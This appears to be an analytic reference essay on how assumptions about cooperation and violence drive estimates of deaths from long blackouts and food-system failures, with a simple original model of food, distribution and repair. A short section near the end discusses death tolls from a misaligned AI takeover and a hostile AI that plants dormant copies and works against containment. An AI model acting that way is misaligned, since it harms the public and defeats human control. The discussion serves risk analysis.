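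The public mostly behaved well during the 2025 Iberian blackout. People directed traffic, gave strangers lifts and gathered around battery radios, and police reported no wave of looting. At least seven people died in Spain, including three members of one family who apparently breathed fumes from a faulty generator, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Calm streets made it easier for staff to get to work, but the grid came back because engineers could draw on power stations, plans and neighbouring countries.

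### When equipment is broken

Most of the equipment in Spain and Portugal was undamaged. In Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria severely damaged 80 per cent of the power system in September 2017, and a month later engineers had restored less than 20 per cent of the island's electricity (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters*). The last homes got power back after about 11 months. The blackout contributed to an estimated 2,975 excess deaths (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience*), though that estimate also covers the storm's other effects.

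Puerto Ricans helped each other a great deal. Residents opened communal kitchens, and a community centre in Adjuntas let people use its solar power for medical equipment. In San Sebastián, the mayor put together a crew of municipal workers, retired electricity workers and volunteers, who repaired local lines. This is probably the best example of neighbours restoring a grid, but the crew included experienced electricity workers, and the lines they repaired needed power from the rest of the island.

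Puerto Rico's electricity company was bankrupt and short of staff and spare parts. It waited more than a month to ask mainland utilities for crews, and it gave a large contract to a tiny Montana company, then cancelled the contract. Poles, cables and workers had to come by sea or air. Better organisation would have shortened the blackout, but local cooperation would not have produced the tens of thousands of new poles the grid needed.

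Ukraine has repaired its grid while Russia was trying to destroy it. On 23 November 2022, Russian missiles disconnected all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control from the grid and left most of the country without power. Engineers reconnected the plants within about two days. Russian forces have since hit many of the same sites again, sometimes while crews were working there, and have killed more than 100 energy workers. In the spring of 2024, attacks disabled about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand.

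Ukrainian crews kept working despite the danger, but they also had outside help. Ukraine had connected its grid to Europe's in March 2022, so it could import electricity, and foreign governments sent money, generators and transformers, some of them from disused power stations. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that people will repair infrastructure under attack, but not that they could do it without allies. Against a hostile AI system, engineers would also need controls and phone lines they could trust.

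A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build it to order. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, reported that the average wait for a transformer had grown from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks, and that large ones took 80 to 210 weeks. These waits occurred while factories, ports and railways were working. In an emergency, engineers could move spare transformers or bypass damaged ones, so a region would not necessarily be without power for two years, but it might have only part of the power it needed.

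*Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (NIAC, 2018) considered an outage lasting weeks or months across several states and affecting tens of millions of people. American electricity companies normally lend each other crews after a storm under mutual aid agreements. NIAC defined a catastrophic outage as one that exceeds what those agreements can provide, and it found existing plans inadequate for one.

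The council also found that people no longer keep enough essentials at home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Start prepping! Electric grid ‘prime target’ of terrorists, ‘profound threat,’ says council* (2018). The council recommended that households aim to store 14 days of supplies and that officials plan "community enclaves", where people could find several essential services together. These measures would give engineers more time and would draw on things neighbours do well.

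### Why supply chains are harder to restart

NIAC was also concerned that essential services depend on each other. During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas grid operators cut power to prevent a total collapse and unintentionally cut off some of the gas facilities that supplied the power stations. Some gas companies had never told their electricity suppliers which sites were essential.

A grid has control room operators who can decide what to do first, but nobody has that role for the diesel supply. Several different companies have to pump the crude oil, refine it, test the fuel and truck it to a farm. A town with a mill, grain and a generator can make flour until the fuel runs out, but it can't build a refinery to make more.

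Suppose ten organisations must each do their part before diesel reaches a farm. If each has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, and the chances are independent, all ten succeed about 60 per cent of the time. If each has an 80 per cent chance, all ten succeed only about 11 per cent of the time. People could therefore be quite cooperative and still have no fuel. If each job had a second organisation that could do it, also with an 80 per cent chance, the overall chance would rise from about 11 to about 66 per cent.

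### Do distant organisations have a reason to cooperate?

In *Disaster Behavior: Altruism or Alliance?*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that self-interest can explain why people cooperate in disasters. He saw a community as an alliance that benefits its members. In ordinary times, people may do little for it because it will survive without their help. When a disaster threatens the alliance, each member has a selfish reason to help keep it going.

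*From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) puts the idea in mathematical form, using an imaginary island where each person builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so if person *i* builds a wall of height *xᵢ*, everyone's protection is min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*). Whoever builds the lowest wall can't rely on the neighbours' efforts, because their own land floods too. With most public goods, by contrast, contributions add up, and each person is tempted to let others do the work.

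Parts of a black start resemble the sea wall. If the workers at the dam, the control room or the phone company do nothing, everyone else's work may be useless. Hirshleifer's argument therefore extends to strangers in principle, since a refinery worker and a grid engineer who have never met both need the power back.

But the argument has a weakness that matters more over long distances. If one islander builds nothing, the others gain nothing by building, so it is also stable for everyone to do nothing. Islanders can walk along the beach to see who is working, but a gas engineer 400 kilometres from a power station can't see whether its operators have turned up. If she thinks they haven't, it makes sense for her to stay with her family and look for food.

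John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a similar game in 1990. Players chose a level of effort, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest level anyone in the group had chosen. In groups of 14 to 16, effort soon fell to the minimum. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached the highest level. The experiment shows that people who all want the same result can fail to achieve it because they doubt each other. It doesn't show that engineers would give up, because the players were students who could not talk to each other and were playing for small sums.

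Spain largely avoided this problem because the grid operator and the power companies had already agreed on restoration plans for seven zones, and the law required certain plants to take part. The restart therefore did not depend on spontaneous cooperation. Each company knew what the others were meant to do and could phone to check. Drills serve the same purpose, and ENTSO-E's experts recommended testing black-start plants every three years.

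Organisations that share the goal of a restart can still compete for what they need to survive until then. Two hospitals may both want the grid restored next month but compete for the last tanker of diesel tonight. An engineer with hungry children faces a similar conflict, and may stop working on the grid to find food for them. A government, a company or neighbours with food to spare could remove much of that conflict by feeding her family.

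## What do existing estimates assume about violence and cooperation?

The best-known estimate of deaths from a long blackout is that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year. People often attribute it to the EMP Commission, a panel the US Congress created to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP). A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces such a pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area.

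### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

The figure goes back at least to 10 July 2008, when the commission's chairman, William Graham, testified in Congress (House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). Representative Roscoe Bartlett told Graham about *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication. In the book, an EMP attack shuts down infrastructure across the country, and a year later 90 per cent of Americans are dead. New York City has 25,000 people left, while communities in the hills of North Carolina lose 80 per cent of their people.

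Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." In William Forstchen's novel, many people die of hunger and disease, and the town at the centre of the story fights a gang of cannibals. The number therefore came from a story that included violence, although neither man mentioned violence in this exchange.

Graham said that nobody has experience of losing the infrastructure in a country of 300 million people, most of whom can't feed themselves. He thought that probably about 10 per cent of them, or 30 million, could survive "as a basically rural economy".

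This figure comes from a comparison with the past, not a calculation of deaths. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more. Settlers were still clearing new farms, and the country exported grain. If Graham had picked 1880, when the population was about 50 million, the same reasoning would have given 83 per cent dead instead of 90.

At the yield Denkenberger and colleagues cite for farming without industry, 300 million people would need about 50 million hectares of grain, plus some land for seed. American farmers now harvest roughly 120 million hectares. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review in *Energy, Sustainability and Society*, reports that Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, described a more serious obstacle to Congress in 2004. He said that farm machines would stop without fuel and that the country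 no longer had the horses and mules of the 1880s. People would miss the harvest and starve the following winter. The number who starved would depend partly on how many workers, tools and animals the survivors could get to the fields in time, which Graham's comparison leaves out.

By 2015 witnesses were presenting the figure as an estimate in its own right. In May, Peter Vincent Pry, who had served on the commission, told a congressional hearing that up to 90 per cent of Americans could die through starvation, disease and societal collapse. In July, according to Power Magazine's *Expert* (2015), former Central Intelligence Agency director James Woolsey told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, one that two-thirds of the population would die within a year or so and the other of 90 per cent. The US population was then about 320 million, so the two estimates differ by about 75 million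 deaths. Woolsey listed "social disruption" among the causes, along with hunger and lack of water.

Woolsey said that the commission's 2008 report dealt briefly with the subject, but the passage quoted in *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* says only that "many people will die". In the summary of its July 2017 report, the commission wrote that a long blackout could kill "a large fraction of the American people", according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. The commission also noted that the country had fewer than 60 million people in the 1800s. Using 60 million as the limit on survivors, twice Graham's 30 million, would imply about 82 per cent dead.

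The 2019 review found no published model behind the 90 per cent claim and could not validate a primary source for it. It traces the claim to Pry's testimony and does not mention the 2008 hearing. The exchange between Bartlett and Graham at that hearing supplies part of the missing source, but the only support it offers is a novel and a rough comparison. The figure may still be about right for some failures, but nobody has published a calculation that would show which ones.

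Pry, Woolsey and the commission all include social disruption or collapse among the causes of death, but none says what share of the deaths it accounts for. Someone who thinks people would mostly cooperate therefore can't subtract the deaths that depend on assuming they wouldn't.

Pry described behaviour in more detail in *Life Without Electricity*, which the Washington Examiner summarises. In his account, looting makes a dusk-to-dawn curfew necessary, people flee their homes, and workers spend their time scavenging for food and water. Order has not broken down completely, because a curfew needs police who still come to work. Some of the behaviour he describes, such as melting snow for water, could also happen in a bad week after an ice storm.

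The estimates also depend on assumptions about transport. Graham agreed with Bartlett that most people could travel only on foot after a very strong pulse. But *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* reports that the commission found only minor damage to vehicles in tests at about a quarter of that strength. If lorries still ran and could get fuel, food deliveries would depend on how the drivers and the people along the road behaved.

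### How Rodriguez gets from 4 billion people to 100 million or fewer

Luisa Rodriguez explains much more of her reasoning in a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum analysis of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction. In her mildest case, a pandemic kills half of humanity and leaves about 4 billion people, with roads, buildings and power lines intact. She doubts that food, water, power and government would then fail everywhere for more than six months, but she considers what would happen if they did.

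Rodriguez accepts that people usually cooperate after disasters, citing the sociologists, but argues that this research doesn't apply because the survivors could not expect help. She expects armed groups to seize the remaining supplies, "killing their competitors or letting them starve to death". In her concluding example, violent competition reduces the 4 billion survivors of the pandemic to between 10 and 100 million, which means at least 97.5 per cent of them die.

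In her section on conflict, violence leaves hundreds of millions of people or fewer, with supplies that might last a decade. She says she based that number on how many people the supplies could support and on how many hunter-gatherers the Earth could feed (about 10 million), and she did not calculate it from rates of killing. She estimated that the leftover supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year. If 4 billion people could eat for one year, 400 million could eat for ten, provided the food kept, which is close to her figure. In her estimate, food therefore mostly determines how many people survive, and violence explains how the population falls to that number.

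Most of the deaths would also have to come from hunger. At the rate of killing in South Sudan's civil war, about 18 million out of 4 billion people would die violently in a year, which is less than half of one per cent. Rodriguez makes a similar point about a nuclear war that leaves 800 million people alive. She doubts that conventional fighting could kill them all, given that the Second World War killed about 75 million.

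A lack of food does not explain why as few as 10 million people might survive. Rodriguez cites an estimate that subsistence farming could support up to 3 billion people, and she thinks more than 50 million existing subsistence farmers would very likely have the skills and resources to manage without modern systems. If only 10 million people survived, most of those farmers must have died too. The most obvious cause in her account is conflict, which is also the part she offers the least evidence for.

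Her figures vary a good deal within the text:

| What Rodriguez is estimating, starting from 4 billion people | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Summary: people who can live on leftover goods at first | Several billion |
| Summary: people who survive indefinitely | Several tens of millions |
| Section on food and water: people who learn enough to survive indefinitely | Millions to hundreds of millions, possibly a few billion |
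| Section on conflict: people left after the violence | Hundreds of millions or fewer |
| Concluding example: people left after the violence | 10–100 million |
| Concluding example: people who survive after supplies run out | Up to 10 million by hunting and gathering, or hundreds of millions by advanced farming |

Some of the figures differ because she is describing different stages. But 10 to 100 million people would need at least several generations to grow into hundreds of millions of farmers. Anyone who quotes only the 10 to 100 million is choosing one of the gloomier figures.

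Rodriguez also makes two conflicting assumptions about behaviour. Her food calculation assumes that nothing spoils before people eat it, or that they deliberately eat the most perishable food first. Eating food in that order would take a lot of coordination, but her section on conflict assumes that people are fighting over the same food. She warns that supplies could run out much sooner if her assumption about spoilage is wrong.

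Rodriguez is right that disaster research provides little evidence about people who expect no help, but that doesn't mean they would fight. People in Leningrad kept queuing for bread through months of starvation, and Sudanese volunteers ran kitchens while armed men were killing some of them. Both groups had some supplies from outside, so these cases don't prove her wrong, but they are better evidence than she had for her "almost certainly".

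Rodriguez expects the violence to mostly stop once there is enough food for the survivors, because more fighting would be irrational. But Liberia's warlords kept fighting over timber and diamonds, and groups that fear each other may attack even when both would prefer peace. Fighting could also reduce the food supply, as it did when Russian peasants sowed less. The population might then fall well below what the land could have supported.

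In her most extreme case, only 800,000 people survive, with supplies that would in theory last at least 50 years. She expects groups to avoid or fight one another for months or years, then to join together because larger groups can divide up work. Violence in her analysis therefore depends largely on the amount of food per person. This is a reasonable starting point, although violence broke out in New York in 1977 and Algiers Point in 2005 without a food shortage.

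Rodriguez acknowledges that her work is rough. She reports spending one to two hours on the section about conflict, compared with five to ten on survival without food, water and power systems, and lists speculation among her sources on conflict. This matters little for her own question, which is whether humanity would go extinct. If the 4 billion survivors lived in 400 groups of 10 million, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, she calculates that the chance of extinction would still be only 1.7 per cent. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she acknowledges that shared distrust could affect all of them. But even a large error in the number of survivors would leave humanity far from extinction, while it could change an estimate of deaths by hundreds of millions.

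### Breakdown without preparation, cooperation with it

Denkenberger and colleagues expect people to splinter into small groups if no preparations are made, but they also describe a more cooperative outcome with preparation. In that scenario, once small power cuts have begun, a government warns that larger ones are likely within two days and advises people to store water. After the grid fails, messages over the shortwave network tell people to begin plans made in advance, and city residents move to the countryside to help bring in the harvest.

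The main text cites no study showing that people would behave in either way. A good plan would plausibly make cooperation easier, since the grid operators in Spain benefited from one. But moving millions of hungry people is much harder than restarting power stations, and the people receiving them would have to agree to share.

The main text also gives no number of deaths. Its model estimates how much of humanity's long-term potential would be lost if industry failed worldwide. People asked at a 2018 conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, gave an average answer of 16 per cent. The researchers also ran the model with figures from a co-author, Anders Sandberg, whose average was 7 per cent.

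People at the conference chose between broad ranges, and half chose 10 to 100 per cent, which the researchers recorded as 30 per cent. Someone who expected most cities to recover could therefore have given the same answer as someone who expected people never again to cooperate beyond their own clan.

The two sets of figures differ even more on how much preparation would help. The conference answers implied that spending about $30 million on communications, instructions and plans would reduce the loss by 40 per cent on average, while Sandberg's figures implied 3 per cent. Part of that gap could reflect different views of whether people would follow the plan, but we can't tell because the model has no separate variable for violence or cooperation. Denkenberger directs an organisation that promotes these preparations, which is a reason to want independent estimates of their effect.

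### Putting a probability on cooperation

An unsigned spreadsheet, *Expected famine mortality rates in global cooling scenarios*, represents one kind of cooperation as a number. It estimates deaths after atmospheric soot cools the Earth, as it might after a nuclear war. This scenario does not require a power failure.

In the spreadsheet, the chance of efficient trade in food is 80 per cent with 5 million tonnes of soot and 20 per cent with 150 million tonnes. The chance of considerable adaptation falls less, from 90 to 80 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 45 million to about 5.9 billion, out of a world population of 8.1 billion, mainly because there is much less food but also because trade is more likely to fail.

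The spreadsheet has no row for violence. The chance that trade fails may account for some of it, because countries at war rarely sell each other grain. But governments can also stop trade peacefully by banning exports, and violence within a country could stop food from reaching people even if ships kept arriving.

The calculation also treats adaptation and trade as independent. With 47 million tonnes of soot, this gives a 14 per cent chance that both fail. If disorder tended to stop both at once, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent, and expected deaths would change too. The probabilities are unsourced, and with no named author it is hard to know how much expertise went into them. Still, a reader who thinks trade has a 50 per cent chance of surviving can enter that figure and see how the estimate changes, which is not possible with the 90 per cent claim.

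### Deaths from an AI takeover

Estimates of deaths from misaligned AI usually concern a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over people. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, argues that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction seems unlikely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. In the introduction, he states no assumption about how survivors would treat each other.

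People debating these estimates tend to focus instead on how the AI systems would behave. They disagree about how much the systems would gain by killing humans, and whether they would use a tiny share of their resources to keep humans alive. A takeover could kill people directly, or it could leave the electricity and water on for everyone who submitted, so estimates of its death toll can't be used for an infrastructure failure.

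Greenblatt also thinks that, on typical views, people shouldn't act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 25 per cent of humanity rather than 90 per cent. This may be true for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover. But the difference would matter to a government deciding whether to cut off its own electricity to stop a rogue system, because it would have to weigh deaths from the takeover against deaths from the power cut.

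In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Because the report is about extinction, it doesn't include a death toll for a long blackout.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. That is a good standard for death estimates too, but none of the estimates here includes separate evidence that hunger would lead to widespread violence.

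| Source | Scenario | Deaths | Assumption about behaviour | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, in the House Armed Services Committee transcript | EMP attack on the United States | About 90% in a year | None stated | A novel, and a comparison with an earlier rural population |
| Woolsey, in Power Magazine | US grid down for a year or two | Two-thirds or 90% | Social disruption causes some deaths | The commission's 2008 report |
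| EMP Commission's 2017 report, in the Washington Examiner | Long US blackout | "A large fraction" | Societal collapse causes some deaths | A comparison with the 1800s |
| Rodriguez | Food, water and power systems fail after a pandemic kills half of humanity | At least 3.9 billion of the remaining 4 billion, in her concluding example | Armed groups fight until there is enough food for those left | A rough food calculation, interviews and speculation |
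| Denkenberger and colleagues | Worldwide loss of industry | No number in the main text | Splintering without preparation, cooperation with it | A hypothetical case, a conference poll and Sandberg's estimates |
| *Expected famine mortality rates in global cooling scenarios* | Soot cools the Earth | 45 million to 5.9 billion | A 20–80% chance of efficient trade, and no separate allowance for violence | Probabilities without sources beside them |
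| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Misaligned AI takes over | "Large fractions" of people | None stated in the introduction | Speculative argument |

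## How much does the assumption change the number of deaths?

None of the published estimates lets a reader change how violent people are and see how the number of deaths changes. The small model below, which is original to this reference, lets the reader do this. Its percentages only illustrate how killing, food distribution and repair combine, and do not predict how many people would die.

### A model with four numbers

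Imagine a region that has lost its infrastructure and must wait for normal food deliveries to resume. Four numbers describe it:

- *f* is the food available, as a share of what the whole population needs during the wait.
- *e* is the share of that food that reaches people who need it. The rest rots, burns, sits in hoards or stays behind a closed road.
- *b* is the share of people who die of other causes, such as untreated illness, dirty water and cold.
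- *v* is the share of the remaining people who die by violence.

The surviving share of the population is

min[(1 − *b*)(1 − *v*), *f* × *e*]

Here (1 − *b*)(1 − *v*) is the share of people left after illness and violence, and *f* × *e* is the share that the delivered food can keep alive. The smaller of the two is the share who survive.

In every case below, *b* is 5 per cent. Under the cooperation assumption, *v* is 0.1 per cent and *e* is 0.9, while under the breakdown assumption, which is meant to be extreme, *v* is 5 per cent and *e* is 0.5. If the wait lasts a year, 0.1 per cent is slightly below the rate of recorded murders for ration cards in Leningrad, and 5 per cent is about eleven times the rate of killing in South Sudan's civil war.

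| Food available (*f*) | Deaths with cooperation | More killing only | Worse distribution only | Deaths with breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 46% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The assumption matters most when the region has enough food for everyone. It then changes the share of people who die by 35 percentage points, compared with 24 points when there is food for 60 per cent of people and six points when there is food for 15 per cent. Even six points is 18 million people in a country of 300 million, and it cuts the number of survivors nearly in half.

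### Why more killing can leave the total unchanged

Suppose the imaginary city of one million people has food for 600,000, and 90 per cent of it reaches people. That feeds 540,000. Illness and other causes kill 50,000. If violence kills another 950, about 409,000 people starve. If violence kills 47,500 instead, about 362,000 starve. The total number of deaths is 460,000 either way, because each killing leaves a ration for somebody who would otherwise have starved.

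When food is the limit, killing mostly changes who dies, because the food victims would have eaten keeps others alive. In this city, violence would have to kill more than 43 per cent of the people who had survived illness to raise the total number of deaths. When there is plenty of food, killings don't prevent any starvation, so the extra violence raises deaths from 5 to 10 per cent.

Lost food has no such offset, because flour that rots in a locked warehouse feeds nobody. If *e* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the same city can feed only 300,000 people and another 240,000 die.

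This also explains how a survey could find few violent deaths after a breakdown that killed many people. In the breakdown case, 700,000 people die, and violence directly kills 47,500 of them, or about 7 per cent. But 240,000 of the 700,000, about a third, would have lived if people had cooperated.

### What faster repair adds

The calculation so far assumes that people's behaviour doesn't affect how much food there is or how long it has to last. But cooperation could also bring normal deliveries back sooner. Suppose the city has 7.2 months' worth of food. If cooperation shortens the failure from twelve months to eight, the share of the food it needs that it already has, *f*, rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and deaths fall from 46 to 19 per cent.

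The gap between cooperation and breakdown then grows from 24 percentage points to 51. Slightly more than half of the gap comes from repair and the rest from distribution. Killing adds nothing to it unless the victims include the drivers and engineers whose work the city needs.

A hostile AI system might prevent much of this gain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which an intelligent opponent adapts and works against the response. He warns that such a system could leave dormant copies on many devices, and that people should remove the threat before they relax containment measures. Engineers might therefore have to leave repaired equipment switched off. If people cooperated well but the failure still lasted twelve months, deaths would stay at 46 per cent.

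### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that victims of violence die early enough to leave their rations to others. If all 47,500 victims in the city instead ate normally for six months before dying, total deaths would rise from 46 to about 48 per cent. If they all died on the last day of the year, the figure would be about 51 per cent. Even this increase is smaller than the one caused by poor distribution.

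The model gives full rations to everyone who survives and nothing to anyone else. No real city could do this, because people who starve also eat something first, leaving less for everyone else. If each person who starved in the cooperative city had first eaten a month's food, total deaths would be about 50 per cent instead of 46.

Another simplification is that *b* stays at 5 per cent whatever people do. Robbers who block flour deliveries would also block insulin, so more people would probably die of illness in a breakdown. This would not change the breakdown figures much, because food is the limit in all three. Even with plenty of food, *b* would have to exceed about 37 per cent before it raised the total.

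The four numbers also affect each other. Fear of murder can keep lorry drivers at home, which lowers *e*, and hunger can lead people to rob, which raises *v*. An estimator who raises only *v* therefore leaves out most of the harm violence does.

### When equal shares help and when they don't

Sharing food equally may save more lives than giving some people full rations and others nothing, depending on how bad the shortage is.

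Suppose ten people must wait 100 days for a harvest. A full ration keeps a person healthy, and six-tenths of a ration keeps them thin but alive. Anyone who gets less dies before the harvest. The table shows how many people live.

| Rations in store | Full rations for as many as possible | Equal shares for all ten | Six-tenths of a ration for as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7 live | 10 live | 10 live |
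| 400 | 4 live | 0 live | 6 live |

With 700 rations, everyone survives under equal sharing, but three people starve under the full-ration rule. With 400, equal sharing gives each person four-tenths of a ration, and everyone dies. The food could have kept six people alive, but only if the group had refused to feed the other four.

Equal sharing would rarely kill everybody, because children, large men and people with infections need different amounts of food, and each death leaves more for the others. But a whole community could become too weak to plant crops, make repairs or travel before enough people had died to relieve the shortage.

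The cooperation case gives a rough idea of where that danger begins. If a full ration is 2,100 kilocalories a day and the region has 90 per cent of the food it needs, equal shares come to about 1,800 kilocalories for each person still alive. The Minnesota volunteers lived on 1,600 to 1,800 for 24 weeks, so equal sharing might save most of the people who make up the 19 per cent death toll, at least for some months. With 60 per cent of the food, the share is about 1,200 kilocalories, and many people would probably die in a long failure. With 15 per cent, it is about 300, roughly the energy in the smaller bread ration in Leningrad.

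In a severe shortage, assuming cooperation could mean assuming that everybody shares until nobody can work, or that people accept a rule under which some of them starve. The second is much harder to imagine without armed guards, because those who got nothing would have a strong reason to attack the food store. People would also seldom know whether the shortage was that severe. A town with 400 rations has enough for everyone if the power returns in 40 days, so a reliable repair date could help people judge whether to share equally.

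### How much food would there be?

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) estimates how long American stocks could feed the country's whole population if every crop in the world died at once and the United States could not trade. Stocks are lowest in September, just before farmers harvest most of the maize and soya, and would then last an estimated 21 to 22 months. In December, they would last almost 70 months.

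For these figures, Richards assumes that people eat an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day and that they eat all the edible crops, leaving none for animals or biofuel. Consumers also cut their waste from about 33 per cent of food to about 13 per cent. With the usual waste, September's stored crops would last about 475 days instead of 617. Richards also assumes that the country's infrastructure works, so lorries, mills and freezers can turn a silo of animal feed into meals.

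Freezers are especially important for meat. The country's chickens, pigs and cows could in theory feed it for 165 days, but Richards expects them to provide only about 44 days of food after losses in slaughter, processing and storage. Without electricity, people would probably save even less of the meat.

September's stored crops would provide 709 days of food before any waste, so *f* would be about 1.9 for a one-year failure, even without a harvest. The well-known claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die in that year implies that only about 5 per cent of this food would reach people. That might happen if almost nothing were transported. But the food would exist, so the claim is mainly about transport and organisation.

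Most of the world has less food stored. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) cites global reserves of four to seven months. Without any harvest, *f* would be about 0.33 to 0.58 for a year, and deaths in the cooperation case would be between 48 and 70 per cent.

Crops would keep growing after an infrastructure failure. Moersdorf and colleagues related current yields of wheat, maize, rice and soya in small areas across the world to the fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery that farmers used there, then predicted yields after a global loss of electricity. In the first year, while some supplies remained, average yields would fall by between 15 per cent for soya and 37 per cent for wheat. Once supplies had run out, the losses would be 35 to 48 per cent. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75 per cent, while African yields would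 fall by about 26 per cent, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs.

These losses would be terrible, but they need not leave the United States short of food. Richards's figures imply that the autumn harvest adds about four years' worth of food for the whole population, most of which now goes to animals, fuel and exports. Moersdorf and colleagues expect North American yields to fall by almost half in the later phase, which would still leave about two years' worth.

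The weak point in this calculation is labour. The study bases its estimate of the harvest per hectare partly on places that already farm without machines and have the workers and animals to do it, which Americans would have to find. If they could work only a quarter of their land, the harvest would feed them for about six months, and *f* would be close to 0.5. The study also leaves out seed supplies and farmers' lack of experience with older methods, and Moersdorf and colleagues accept that actual losses would probably be larger. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was a fall of 60 per cent.

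These apparently physical numbers also depend on some cooperation. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farm machines keep running for the first year because the world's stored diesel, about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, exceeds the 111 million tonnes of oil products that farming uses in a year. Farms would need about three-quarters of that diesel. If hospitals, lorries, armies and thieves took half of it, farmers would have about two-thirds of what they needed. Anyone who uses this study's yields while assuming that cooperation breaks down is therefore making inconsistent assumptions.

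Countries that import food face a similar problem. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, put the later, lower yields into a model of world trade in the same four crops, and found that most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their imports. The model cuts each country's exports to every customer by the same percentage as the fall in its yields.

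Real governments might keep far more of the crop at home. Suppose a country grows half of its food, imports the other half and has nothing to spare. If it loses 40 per cent of both, *f* is 0.6 and deaths in the cooperation case are 46 per cent. If its suppliers also ban all exports, *f* drops to 0.3 and deaths reach 73 per cent, even though people inside the country cooperate just as much. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one ban can lead to others, as governments stop selling because they fear nobody will sell to them. Jehn and colleagues leave out this reaction and the wider social effects of losing industry, so their estimates of import losses are probably too low.

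The most useful work on shorter failures is *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (2024), in which Blouin, Herwix and colleagues model how the American food supply chain is linked to the power grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and workers. They tested the model against the 2019 Venezuelan blackouts. They found that if a cyberattack damaged the grid and repairs took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if people shared them fairly. A year-long recovery from an electromagnetic pulse could bring famine.

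This suggests that the row with plenty of food is the right one for the first months of an American failure, and behaviour matters most in that row. But a week-long blackout in Maracaibo is a weak test of a model that covers a year. Denkenberger also co-wrote all three studies (of yields, trade and the American supply chain), so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### How much of it would reach people?

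There is much less evidence on *e* than on *f*, but enough to justify treating them separately. *Catastrophic risks to food*, a page by ALLFED, the organisation that Denkenberger directs, points out that famines often happen while food still exists, because the people who most need it cannot get it for financial or political reasons.

Richards's target of 13 per cent waste gives an upper limit of about 0.87, close to the 0.9 in the cooperation case. But the target counts only consumer waste, so reaching 0.9 in a region without refrigerators would take remarkably good organisation. It would be easier with dry grain than with milk or meat.

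The 0.5 in the breakdown case is closer to a guess. Estimates of aid that went missing in Somalia ranged from about 10 to 80 per cent, but someone usually eats stolen food. Theft then changes who survives, and it lowers *e* only if the thief takes more than he needs and lets the surplus spoil, feeds it to animals or keeps it from everyone else. So *e* might stay well above 0.5 in a breakdown with a lot of theft and little waste, but it could fall far below that in a city whose food is in silos 300 kilometres away when no lorries are running.

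*Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (2023) models a cut in Ukraine's exports and uses three rules to divide the loss among importing countries: in proportion, evenly, or so as to reproduce existing inequality. It then counts the people who fall below the minimum diet. An estimate for an infrastructure failure could vary the rule for sharing among districts or households in the same way, so that readers could see how many deaths depend on it.

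### Which assumption should an estimate make?

An estimator could assume cooperation, and the physical case for doing so is good. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole, 2016) concludes that farming and other methods that don't need industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. Food systems also cope with a fair amount of stress while institutions work. Arizona State University's *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (2026) describes research on American supply chains from 2018 to 2022, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic and trade disputes.

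Assuming cooperation also shows how many people would die even if everyone behaved well. If that number is high, appeals for calm will not be enough, and a government needs more stored food or spare transformers. The assumption also avoids encouraging the kind of fear among officials that took police away from rescue work in New Orleans.

However, it could be badly wrong as a forecast. It puts deaths at 5 per cent where there is plenty of food, and leaves out all the ways the toll could reach 40 per cent.

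The argument for assuming breakdown starts with the lack of any historical case in which a large modern population shared food for months with no outside supplies and no working government. A few armed men on a main road could also make *e* collapse, however well everyone else behaved. For someone deciding how much grain to store, assuming breakdown is fairly cheap, because storing too much only wastes money, whereas storing too little leads to deaths.

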